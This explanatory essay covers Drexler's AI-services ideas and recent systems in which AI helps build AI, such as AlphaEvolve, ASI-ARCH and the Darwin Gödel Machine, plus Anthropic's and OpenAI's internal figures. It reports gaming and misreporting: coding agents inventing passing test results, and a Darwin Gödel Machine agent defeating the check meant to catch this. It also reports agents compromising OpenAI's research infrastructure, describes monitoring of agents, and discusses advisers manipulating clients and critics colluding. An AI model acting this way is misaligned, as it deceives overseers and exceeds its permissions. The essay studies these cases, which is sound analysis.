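Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made the more general reply in 2018 that one can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. For any rule π for choosing actions, one can define a utility function u over complete histories of the world, with u = 1 for every history in which the system always does what π prescribes and u = 0 for all others. Following π then gives an expected utility of 1, and no other rule can do better. A machine that flicks a switch on and off for ever and the assistant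 that kept paying to go round in a circle therefore each maximise expected utility for some u.

The theorem therefore rules out no behaviour until someone restricts what u may depend on. If u depends only on how much money the assistant has at the end, paying three cents to recover the same design is a mistake. But that restriction assumes the assistant cares about money, and the original question was whether capable systems care about such things. Shah's u also plays no part in how the switch-flicking machine works. The machine doesn't predict outcomes and choose among them, so it isn't goal-directed, even though a utility function describes its behaviour perfectly.

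I find no gap in Shah's construction that would rescue the theorem as a prediction of dangerous aims.

Capable systems could still acquire such aims for other reasons, for example because developers train them on long tasks and reward only the final result.

### Agents by choice and by accident

Even if a service doesn't logically have to become an agent, one large agent might work better. Gwern argued that agents learn better, and a single system also avoids having to pass work between specialists. Critics had also told Drexler that separate systems would be expensive to develop. He answered that most knowledge divides fairly cleanly. Chemistry and financial management have little in common, so separate systems can learn them in parallel. Where jobs do overlap, a shared component can learn more than it would from any one job. A system trained only on roads will rarely see a child chase a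 ball, but a model of human behaviour that also covers playgrounds will have seen it often.

Drexler's best evidence was a Google translation model in which a managing component sent fragments of sentences to a few small "expert" networks out of thousands. The experts specialised without being told to, and the design allowed a model up to a thousand times larger with little loss of efficiency. However, the experts were parts of one network that researchers trained as a whole, so the result supports dividing the labour but gives little reason to build separate systems.

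Another worry is that a set of services might behave as an agent once somebody connects them. Drexler argues that this need not happen even if each service is rational. Suppose three reviewing services rank designs in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Each reviewer is consistent, but no single ranking of the designs matches the group's votes. People can also use disagreement between services by asking one to check another. Drexler expects secret cooperation to be fragile if there are many varied services with no memory of earlier rounds, since one dissenting critic could expose a false answer.

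Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a fully general agent, and that agent-like behaviour might emerge without anyone intending it. For example, a company might connect a planning service to one that executes plans, with a scheduler that feeds the results back to the planner until profits stop rising. Each call to a service is bounded, but the loop keeps optimising for profit as long as it runs. Somebody therefore has to bound the loop as well as its parts, and Drexler left the conditions for doing this safely to further research.

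Buyers may also ask for agents outright. Drexler thought they had little practical reason to, because a customer who wants a spacecraft design doesn't need a designer with goals of its own. He expected people to let AI systems make fast decisions, such as those in missile defence and financial trading. For slower strategic decisions, he thought leaders would want to keep their authority, and a system able to decide well could instead offer them good options. But he thought somebody would probably build general agents unless others actively prevented it, because people have wanted to for so long. He hoped that very capable services would come first and help with security, but they would not come first if a single advance produced both services and agents.

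Even a service that only gives advice can have an incentive to manipulate its clients. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the client adopts it, and there is a 50% chance of that. An adviser scored on results can expect 5 points, or 9 if it describes the plan flatteringly enough to raise the chance to 90%. Drexler would instead score the adviser on the plan's value if the client adopts it, which is 10 either way, so flattery would not raise the score. This removes one of the incentives for manipulation that worried Yudkowsky. But Drexler expected competition to bring it back, because companies that depend on demand will favour advisers that customers find appealing.

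### What happened after 2019

Drexler's later essay *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* describes the process as already under way. Researchers once derived the mathematics for training each new family of networks by hand. Software such as Theano automated this work and opened the field to many more people. Newer methods for choosing training settings often need about a tenth of the computation required to try every combination on a grid. Drexler argues that removing one bottleneck brings only a modest gain, while removing all of them would be revolutionary. If a round of research takes ten days, four of them spent on coding, then coding ten times faster shortens the round to 6.4 days, while doing everything ten times faster shortens it to one day.

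The forecasts about how research would change have done better than those about what the systems would look like:

| Expected in 2019 | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Tools automate AI research piece by piece, and people move towards setting tasks and judging results | Largely right. AI systems write most new code at several companies, while people set priorities |
| Developers release fixed systems and build the upgrades centrally | Mostly right. Use does not normally change a model's weights, though some agents keep notes |
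| Models learn from large bodies of text to predict what people approve of | Right. Developers use language models to judge other models' behaviour |
| Separate systems provide separate services, and an efficient translator can't plan a route | Wrong. One language model can translate, write code and plan |
| General agents are harder to build than services and arrive later | Mostly wrong. Developers make agents by adding tools and further training to models that also provide services |
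| General agents offer buyers little extra value | Doubtful. Companies compete to build them, though a customer may use one for a single bounded job |

Drexler has acknowledged that he expected specialised systems. He now says that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can fit one model to a job with instructions or some extra training. He also accepts that language models weaken his argument about the complexity of combining many abilities in one system, and that general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* still argues that open arrangements of many tools would be as useful as a single powerful agent and less risky. In these arrangements, a language model can interpret requests, operate the specialised tools and review their results.

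General models change what it means for a service to be bounded. In Drexler's 2019 proposal, a translation service was supposed to be unable to do anything else. When a hospital uses a general model to translate, the limits are mostly outside the model, in its instructions, the tools it can use and its time limit. The same weights may be running experiments for an AI company at the same time. If the model had a persistent goal, it would bring that goal to both jobs, and giving each job a deadline would not remove it.

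Using one model for many roles also weakens the system of critics. Drexler listed similarity among systems as a condition that makes collusion easier, and copies of one model are about as similar as systems can be. Developers can vary the copies through training and instructions, but instructions alone leave the weights unchanged. A model from another company would probably be a more independent critic. For some jobs, an ordinary program that runs the proposed code and measures the result would be enough.

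## Programs that search for better AI: AlphaEvolve, ASI-ARCH and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Several systems already use an ordinary program as the critic. A language model proposes a change to some part of an AI system, a program runs the changed version and scores it, and versions that score well become starting points for further changes. This is similar to the simple search that made random edits to training code and kept the fastest versions, except that a language model can read the code before editing it.

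### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaEvolve to improve programs whose quality a computer can measure. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe what the user has to provide. One item is a working first version of the program, however crude, with markers around the parts that may change. The other is an evaluation function that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

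1. It takes a program from its database to serve as the parent, along with a few others that may contain useful ideas.

2. It assembles a prompt from these programs, their scores, the instructions and any background material, such as equations or research papers.

3. A language model replies with an edit, giving the lines to replace and the new lines. In the 2025 system the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash produced ideas in bulk, while the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally contributed a better one.

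4. The evaluator runs the edited program. It starts with small, easy tests so that it can drop faulty versions cheaply, and may spend around 100 hours of computing on a single candidate.

5. The program goes into the database with its scores. The database keeps a varied population as well as the top scorers, since a mediocre program may contain an idea that a later edit can use.

AlphaEvolve's performance depends on both building on its earlier programs and the quality of the model. When Novikov and colleagues gave the model the same initial program every time, or used only a small model, AlphaEvolve did clearly worse at finding faster ways to multiply matrices. FunSearch, the laboratory's earlier system, needed millions of model outputs, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands.

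AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method for such matrices, from 1969, needed 49. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplication, but it was more mundane work, not this discovery, that made Google's own AI cheaper to train.

On Google's chips, a small program called a kernel multiplies large matrices in blocks. The best block size depends partly on the shapes of the matrices and the chip's memory. Engineers used to spend months writing rules for choosing it, or ran a separate search for each shape. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by its running time on real chips. The engineers collected shapes from actual use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and kept the rest for testing. The resulting rule made the kernels 23% faster on average than the experts' rule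 did, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The rule could not make the answers wrong, because it changed only how the chip divides the work.

AlphaEvolve also wrote a short formula for deciding which machine in a data centre should take a waiting job. A machine can run out of memory while its processor still has spare capacity, and the formula reduces this waste. Google tested it in a simulator and then deployed it across its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. The engineers preferred the formula to a neural network trained for the same task partly because they could read it. In a third project, AlphaEvolve sped up the attention kernel of a transformer, the usual design for language models, by 32%, though the kernel was for running a model, not training one.

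AlphaEvolve contributed less to chip design in 2025. It removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chip, the TPU, but software used later in the design process found the same saving independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that engineers now regularly use the system to design the next generation of TPUs, and that one of its circuits has gone into the silicon. In two days, the system also found better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use AlphaEvolve since July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025). The payments company Klarna reportedly doubled the training speed of one of its largest models with it. All these figures come from Google, and Klarna's gain may be partly due to its code having more room for improvement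 than Google's.

### Why a much faster kernel saved only 1%

The 23% and the 1% describe the same change, and Amdahl's law connects them. If one part of a job takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the new total is (1 − f) + f/s times the old total. The fraction of time saved is therefore f × (1 − 1/s).

For the kernel, s is 1.23, and 1 − 1/1.23 is about 0.187. A saving of 0.01 then requires f = 0.01/0.187, or 0.053. The kernel can have taken only about 5% of Gemini's training time. (If Google meant 23% less time rather than 23% more speed, the share is just over 4%. The 23% is also an average over many matrix shapes, so neither figure is exact.)

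Each further speed-up of the same size would save less training time. The faster kernel takes up about 4.4% of the shorter training run, so a second 23% speed-up would save 0.8%, and a third about 0.7%. Even reducing the kernel's running time to zero would have saved only about 5% of the original training time. The same law applies to Drexler's example of a research round in which only the coding gets faster.

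Gemini writes AlphaEvolve's edits, so Gemini helped speed up its own training, and Novikov and colleagues describe the result that way. But the process sustains itself only if the saving produces a model that finds larger savings, and 1% of a training run doesn't make a model much better. The engineers' time may matter more. If a job that took months now takes days, they can move on to the next bottleneck sooner, although they still have to find it.

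### ASI-ARCH

AlphaEvolve reduced the computation needed to train an existing kind of model, while ASI-ARCH, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions, searches for new kinds. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on linear attention. A standard transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times the computation. Linear-attention designs avoid most of those comparisons, so the computation only doubles. The search started from DeltaNet, a human-designed linear-attention model.

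In ASI-ARCH, each new design starts from one of the ten best so far. A language-model component called the Researcher reads the results of earlier designs and relevant notes from about 100 papers, then writes the code for the new design. The Engineer trains a small network with that design and repairs the code if it crashes. The Analyzer writes up what seems to have helped or hurt, and later proposals draw on its write-ups.

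The score averages three numbers: the improvement in how well the network predicts text, the improvement on standard tests, and a language model's rating of the design's novelty, efficiency and elegance. Xu and colleagues passed the first two through an S-shaped curve so that no single measurement could dominate. After about 900 experiments the curve had flattened, so the language model's rating counted for relatively more. That rating kept rising to the end. They treat this as a sign of better designs, but the rating would also rise if the designs were being fitted to that model's preferences.

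The system ran 1,773 experiments, all on networks with 20 million parameters (weights), and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the other filters. The researchers tested about 150 of these again at 340 million parameters, and 105 achieved what they call state-of-the-art results under the same test conditions. Those 105 results come from small networks that were trained briefly. The researchers trained only five designs at 1.3 billion parameters. The whole project used about 20,000 GPU hours (a GPU is the type of chip used for most AI training), half of them on the first stage.

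At the largest size, the gains were modest. Over 14 tests, DeltaNet averaged 51.04% and Mamba2, a strong human-made design, averaged 51.38%. The five new designs chosen as finalists averaged between 51.11% and 52.01%. On average, the finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but by only 0.29 points on six new ones.

That drop looks like selection error, which inflates the score of any winner, but the new tests may simply favour DeltaNet. In the same table, Mamba2, which this search had not selected, beat DeltaNet by 0.71 points on the first group of tests but scored 0.13 points below it on the second.

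The score also did not measure training speed directly. Speed affected it only through the language model's assessment, although ASI-ARCH stopped any training run that was more than twice as slow as the baseline. The five finalists train 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and need at least 40% more memory. At the largest size, all the designs trained on the same amount of text. If they had trained for the same length of time, DeltaNet would have trained on more text, and some of the finalists' advantage might have disappeared.

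Xu and colleagues did guard against one kind of reward hacking. If a design mistake gives a network access to the word it is supposed to predict, the network scores very well but learns nothing useful. ASI-ARCH therefore rejected any design whose prediction error was suspiciously low (more than 10% below DeltaNet's). At the second stage, the researchers also checked that changing later words in a text didn't affect how the network processed earlier ones.

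A language model sorted the components of every design by origin, attributing 51.7% to the human literature, 38.2% to the system's own earlier experiments and 10.1% to original invention. Among the 105 successful designs, the share from original invention was only 6.6%. In a shorter run, AI-prepared notes on the literature worked about as well as the researchers' notes, so people may not have to summarise the research, though they still did the research itself.

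The number of successful designs grew roughly in proportion to the number of experiments. Xu and colleagues take this as good news, since more computing leads to more discoveries. We would also expect this pattern from a search that doesn't improve itself. The new networks never replaced the OpenAI models that proposed them, so experiment 1,700 had a larger library to draw on than experiment 100, but the models proposing the designs were no better.

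### From proof to testing: the Darwin Gödel Machine

A system that edits itself might get around that limit. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes a rigorous version. The program starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code and a utility function, along with a routine that searches for proofs. It may rewrite any part of itself, including that routine, as soon as it proves that the rewrite would be useful. The proof must also show that searching for a different rewrite would not be worthwhile. Like seed AI, this machine evaluates every change by the goal it already has.

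Nobody has been able to build a practical version of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, because useful proofs about real AI systems are so hard to find. For example, whether an extra tool would help a coding agent or confuse its model depends on the model's training and the job, and can't be proved from any known set of axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces proof with testing. The system makes a change, and the new version is then tested to see how well it does. Schmidhuber's machine also contains its own utility function, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's objective is a set of programming problems outside the agent.

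The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and a small program that lets it run commands and edit files. The model's weights never change. The agent can rewrite only the program around the model, including its tools, its instructions and its procedure for attempting a task. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents. High scores raise an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.

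2. The parent reads the records of its own test performance, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.

3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200.

4. Every working agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The archive lets the search recover from bad steps. Two ancestors of the best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, did worse than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both and never produced the agents descended from them, including the best one.

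After 80 rounds the best agents could view selected lines of a file, replace exact pieces of text, and make several attempts at a problem before choosing one. The scores rose as follows:

| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (several programming languages), the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full set | 14.2% | 30.7% |
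| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the model | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The two Polyglot rows show selection error more clearly than anything in ASI-ARCH. The first agent does equally well on both sets of tasks, so the full set is no harder for it. The best agent scores more than seven points lower on the full set than on the 50 tasks, because the search picked it for doing well on those 50. Its score on the full set is still more than double the first agent's. The last two rows show that the improvements also help models that were not used in the search.

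Zhang and colleagues removed one component at a time to find out what mattered, and the full system beat both of the reduced versions. In the first, the original agent made all the changes, so its descendants got better at programming but never took over the job of improving agents. Progress was good at first and then tapered off. In the second, the system kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so one bad change could hold back everything that followed.

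The comparison with a fixed improver matters most for recursive self-improvement, because it is evidence that better agents also make better changes. Other projects often lack this comparison. Without it, a score that rises over many rounds may reflect only continued search by a system that is no better at searching. For example, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists SICA, another coding agent that edits itself, as rising from 17% to 53% on 50 tasks with no such comparison.

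It is also unclear whether evolving the program around a model is worth the computing it takes. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. A simpler use of that computing would be to let the original agent try each problem more times. According to *Dalek* (2026), Wang and colleagues compared the two methods with the same feedback and computing, and found that evolving the program does not consistently do better. The evolved agents' improvement with other models suggests that the Darwin Gödel Machine found some features of lasting use, but it doesn't show that the search was the most efficient way to raise the score.

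Later systems change how the Darwin Gödel Machine searches. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses parents by estimating how well all their descendants perform. In the original Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent could not change the rules for choosing parents or its procedure for proposing changes to itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that Hyperagents makes that procedure editable too.

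### An agent that beat the check

Coding models sometimes invent results for tools they never used, such as a passing result for tests that were never run. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce this with the Darwin Gödel Machine by including a check for invented results in the evaluation. One agent raised its score by defeating the check. Such a check has to rely on some record of whether a tool ran, and an agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to tamper with that record.

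Like other reward hacking, this episode can be explained without a standing aim, since an agent could make the same edit by pursuing its task goal too literally. Because the model's weights were frozen, the cheat stayed in the agent's program, where people could find and delete it. But when training rewards a model for cheating, the habit can spread to the rest of its behaviour.

People caught this agent because they were looking at how it got its score, which they could do because the archive keeps every version and its parent. Checking gets harder as the number of versions grows, and the developers also worry that repeated self-editing could make agents too complicated to understand.

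### Training the weights as well

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon, extends this kind of search to a larger model's weights. AI agents took over post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, for NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron. The goal was a high place in a public competition on logic puzzles. People prepared working training code, then did nothing more until the final submission.

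In each of four rounds, eight identical coding agents started from that same code. One measured the unmodified version to show how much results varied by chance, and the other seven each tried a different type of change to the data or the training. Another agent read their reports and wrote the search policy for the next round. The coding agents remembered nothing between rounds. The developers had first tried a team of specialists that built on one another's unfinished work, but errors accumulated and nobody could tell which change had caused which result.

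The competition score rose from 0.80 to 0.86. The best human entry had 0.87, and the system stood eighth among about 4,000 entries at the start of June. Shi and colleagues are more interested in the third round, when the agents raised the internal test score from 0.84 to 0.93, mostly by getting better at one type of puzzle, but the competition score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The controlling agent then asked instead for changes that might lower the internal score but still help in the competition. In the last round, the internal score fell to 0.89 and the competition score rose to 0.86.

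It seems too strong to call this discovery, as the developers do on the grounds that the system changed what counted as evidence. People had already written rules, which the agents could not edit, that made the competition score decisive and treated a gap between the two scores as a warning. The system's ability to detect the gap and respond sensibly is still useful. It also saw the public competition scores after every round and used them to choose its next experiments, so 0.86 may slightly overstate its performance. The result comes from one run, which nobody has repeated.

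The improved Nemotron model did not conduct the next round of research either. The same developers have run the system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, which shows that the process works at those sizes, but they have no human results at those sizes to compare it with.

### Five levels, and an objection

A paper by 35 Chinese researchers sorts self-improving AI into five levels. It appeared on 10 September 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) attributes it to Duan and colleagues and summarises the scale as running from carrying out improvements to improving the process of improvement. People lead most of the work at the lower levels, while at the higher levels the AI system finds its own weaknesses and decides what to do about them.

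Duan and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of recursion, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Recursion is *structural* if a change made in one round affects how a later round works. It is *effective* if the change also leads to better successors when budgets are comparable and the assessment is independent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's recursion is clearly structural, and its comparison with a fixed improver is some evidence that it is also effective. Neither ASI-ARCH's networks nor the model that A-Evolve-Training improves plays a part in later rounds of research. A survey by Wu and colleagues, cited in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), found only limited evidence for improvement that lasts and compounds.

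In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He says programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades without taking over their own development. Real recursive self-improvement would require a system to improve its training and its hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world.

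Bentley is right that the basic search is old. AlphaEvolve's database and the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive both draw on evolutionary computing, and the newer part is a language model that proposes sensible edits. But his list of requirements is less discouraging than he suggests, since AlphaEvolve has improved training code and a chip circuit, and A-Evolve-Training has improved a training recipe. No system does all of this at once, and people connect the pieces, so his objection holds against any claim that the loop is fully closed today. It is weaker as a prediction that AI can't take over more of the work. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, and that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

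Jeff Clune, a senior author of the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, now has a company trying to build self-improving AI. He gives it about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and 50% within five, according to Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*. Clune has an interest in the answer, but even he thinks it is unlikely to arrive within two years.

### What the search does and what people supply

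All four systems improve AI, or parts of it, without anyone having given them a standing aim. They differ in what they keep from one round to the next and in what they change:

| | AlphaEvolve | ASI-ARCH | Darwin Gödel Machine | A-Evolve-Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | Engineers, by writing an evaluation function | Researchers, by defining a three-part score | Researchers, by choosing programming tests | Developers, by entering a competition |
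| What proposes changes | Gemini models | OpenAI models | The agent that the system picks as parent | Identical coding agents |
| What judges them | A program, with people checking some results | Training results and a language model | Programming tests | An internal test and the competition score |
| What carries over | Programs and scores | Designs, results and notes | Agents' code and scores | A search policy and a record of findings |
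| What can reach a successor | Faster code, chip circuits | Network designs | Tools and procedures | A training recipe, and through it the weights |

In the first three systems, the controlling program only samples, runs and filters candidates, while the language models read the results and choose edits aimed at improving them. That makes the models goal-directed within a task, but nothing these systems have achieved required a goal beyond the task.

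Selection can also preserve a trait that looks like a goal. The Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that can no longer edit code, so the ability to self-modify persists in every lineage, even if no agent values it or tries to protect it.

These results don't show that the language models have no standing aims. If Gemini or Claude had such an aim, the search would keep an edit that served it as long as the edit didn't lower the score. People can read a short scheduling formula and see that it contains nothing that serves another aim. They are much less likely to read ASI-ARCH's 1,773 network designs closely, and language models did most of the checking in that system.

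People also choose the target, which takes more work than typing a request. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months with AlphaEvolve working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Often they didn't notice what they had forgotten to specify until they saw the results. Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that humans still decide which part of the code an AI should improve. He considers verification the main obstacle to autonomy, because a loop may stall after one round if the system can't tell whether what it produced is any good.

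People also supply the computing power, and a search uses a lot of it when every test involves training a network. A-Evolve-Training occupied clusters of expensive chips for weeks to complete four rounds. ASI-ARCH could run 1,773 experiments only because its first networks were tiny.

This method is limited most by what its evaluator can score. A program can time a kernel or count solved problems, but the AlphaEvolve paper says that tasks needing manual experiments are outside the system's scope. A successor's honesty is much harder to score. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments included a check for invented tool results, which covers one small part of honesty, and an agent found a way around it.

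## AI-assisted development at Anthropic and OpenAI: what the models do and what people still decide

AlphaEvolve and the other search systems work on problems for which somebody has already defined a way to score solutions. Much of the work at an AI company is never put in that form, but language models now do a large share of it. The size of that share is hard to determine because almost all the figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI chose what to measure and often used their own models to measure it. Toner and colleagues complain that evidence about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Both companies have since released much more information, including some results that are unfavorable to their models.

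### From typing code to reviewing it

People did nearly all the work of building Anthropic's first models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), employees in 2021 to 2023 wrote code and documents on laptops, much as they would have at any other technology company. Then they began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the answers into their editors. From 2025, coding agents could write and edit whole files. Current agents also run the code and can pass hours of work to other agents.

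Before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool Claude Code, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged (accepted into its shared codebase). By Anthropic's count, that share passed 80% in May 2026. The count excludes scripts and experimental code, and the company's leaders have said the share is 90% or more when those are included. Some of the remaining code comes from ordinary software that generates files rather than from people.

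The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much faster the work goes. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. It also polled 130 research employees, whose median estimate of their own speed-up was about four times, and it thinks that figure is somewhat high too. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, has criticised another Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and because people are bad at calibrating their answers to such questions.

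Individual tasks show more clearly what has changed. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and a little text about the problem. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found a debugging option that triggered the crash. It then reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. Anthropic says this took about two hours and would normally have taken two or three days. In another case, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would be unlikely to assign someone to those errors for four years, so part of the gain is work that people would otherwise have left undone.

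Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A second copy of Claude judged what counted as success, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

### Better code, and harder choices

Anthropic gives every new model the same exercise, which is to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

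The starting code evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a speed-up of real training. AlphaEvolve gained 23% on a kernel that experts had already tuned. A person with a month to spend might get well past 4-fold, so the result doesn't show that the model reached thirteen times the limit of human ability. The comparison between models is still sound because they all started from the same code. It shows rapid improvement in their ability to pursue a target that somebody else has set and that a program can check.

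Anthropic also tried to measure models' judgement. It went through Claude Code sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, and found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

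The 64% is easy to misread on its own because Anthropic selected moments when the person had chosen badly. If two equally good researchers, Ann and Ben, each independently pick a good next step 70% of the time, Ben does better than Ann in 70% of the moments when she chose badly and in none of the moments when she chose well. We couldn't tell from either figure that they are equally good.

Anthropic also ran the second comparison and reported it in a footnote. On 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. For a rough estimate of how researchers and models compare overall, suppose every moment in a session belongs to one group or the other, and the researcher goes astray in a fraction p of them. The model then wins in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of all moments, which reaches one half only when p is about 0.68.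 So Anthropic's researchers still choose better than the model on the whole, unless they choose badly about two-thirds of the time.

This result is only as reliable as the judge, which had information about how the researcher's choice turned out but had to estimate how the model's would have, since nobody carried out the model's suggestion. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. Both models were tested on the same moments, so how Anthropic picked those moments can't explain the difference.

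### What it means to "lead" 26% of the work

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. The scale comes from Epoch AI, which had divided the work of a frontier company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's definitions of the upper levels and most of its results:

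| Level | How the work gets done | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Without AI | Under 10%, together with AL1 and AL2 |
| AL1 and AL2 | AI assists a person | (as above) |
| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | About 65% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and deploys it | None |

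The 65% figure comes from subtraction, since more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. In February, the AL4 share had been under 1%.

When Claude "leads" a piece of work, a person has still asked for it and is watching. The index doesn't measure who chooses Anthropic's research directions, so "leads" doesn't mean that Claude chose a quarter of them.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific tasks. Claude analyzed how people and AI carried out each task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. Claude may overrate work done by Claude models, and it might miss what people contributed in conversations that left no record.

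A share of this kind can also rise without people handing over any work. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and people lead all of them. AI then makes it practical to do 35 more that nobody would have bothered with, and AI leads those. Its share is now 35/135, or 26%, but people still lead the original 100. Anthropic's other evidence shows clearly that people there have handed over a lot. But some of the rise since February could come from new work like the 800 fixes, and that part would be weak evidence of how close the company is to needing no people.

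Anthropic also disclosed how it supervises its agents. About 30,000 were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and blocked about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions in the month, that comes to at least 21,000 blocked actions. A second monitor reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company with access comparable to that of its employees. This could eventually reduce reliance on the company's own account for figures like these.

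### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would still work under human supervision.

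In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that its researchers worked, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company points out that its computing power had also grown a lot. Some teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

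OpenAI used a model to classify the outcomes of tasks that researchers had given to agents. Among the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed somebody to step in at least once. That figure excludes failures, so if agents succeeded at 70% of such tasks (a hypothetical number), they would have completed fewer than 35% without help. An intervention might be a single sentence, and human interns need those too. But these tasks would take a person a day or less, while the definition extends to tasks of a few days, and OpenAI reports that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

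The company also sorted what its agents write by type of work, using a list from Epoch AI. The list covers deciding what to work on, design, building, running, analysis and communicating results. In January, most of what the agents wrote was research and infrastructure code. By August, technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown a great deal, but high-level planning was still a minimal part. OpenAI says people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

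OpenAI's managers could stop work on a particular model. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system for a time. It also held back reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it put further restrictions on Astra, its most capable model. The computing power going to Astra-class work fell by 59% in the following week, but research on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed.

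### Two experiments with a score

Both companies hope the same kind of help will speed up alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic has tested this twice.

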